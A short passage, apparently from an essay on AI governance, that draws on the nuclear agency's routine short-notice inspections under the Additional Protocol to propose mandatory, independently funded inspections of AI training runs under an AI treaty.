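The agency has had much more success with a less drastic power. In many countries, a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol lets it visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, including some without nuclear material, to check that a state's declarations are complete. The agency decides when to go and makes more than a hundred of these visits in a typical year. Like the European quotas, the visits work because they are routine and imply no accusation.

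An AI treaty could make inspection requests mandatory in the clearest cases, so that no official had to decide whether to make them. If an alarm went off and the operator's records did not explain it within two days, the secretariat would have to request an inspection, and the council could stop it only by a large majority. States could still request inspections themselves, since a whistleblower might know about a run that no meter had recorded. The inspectors would also need money that an accused government could not withhold, for example from a fund to which every party had paid two years' dues in advance.
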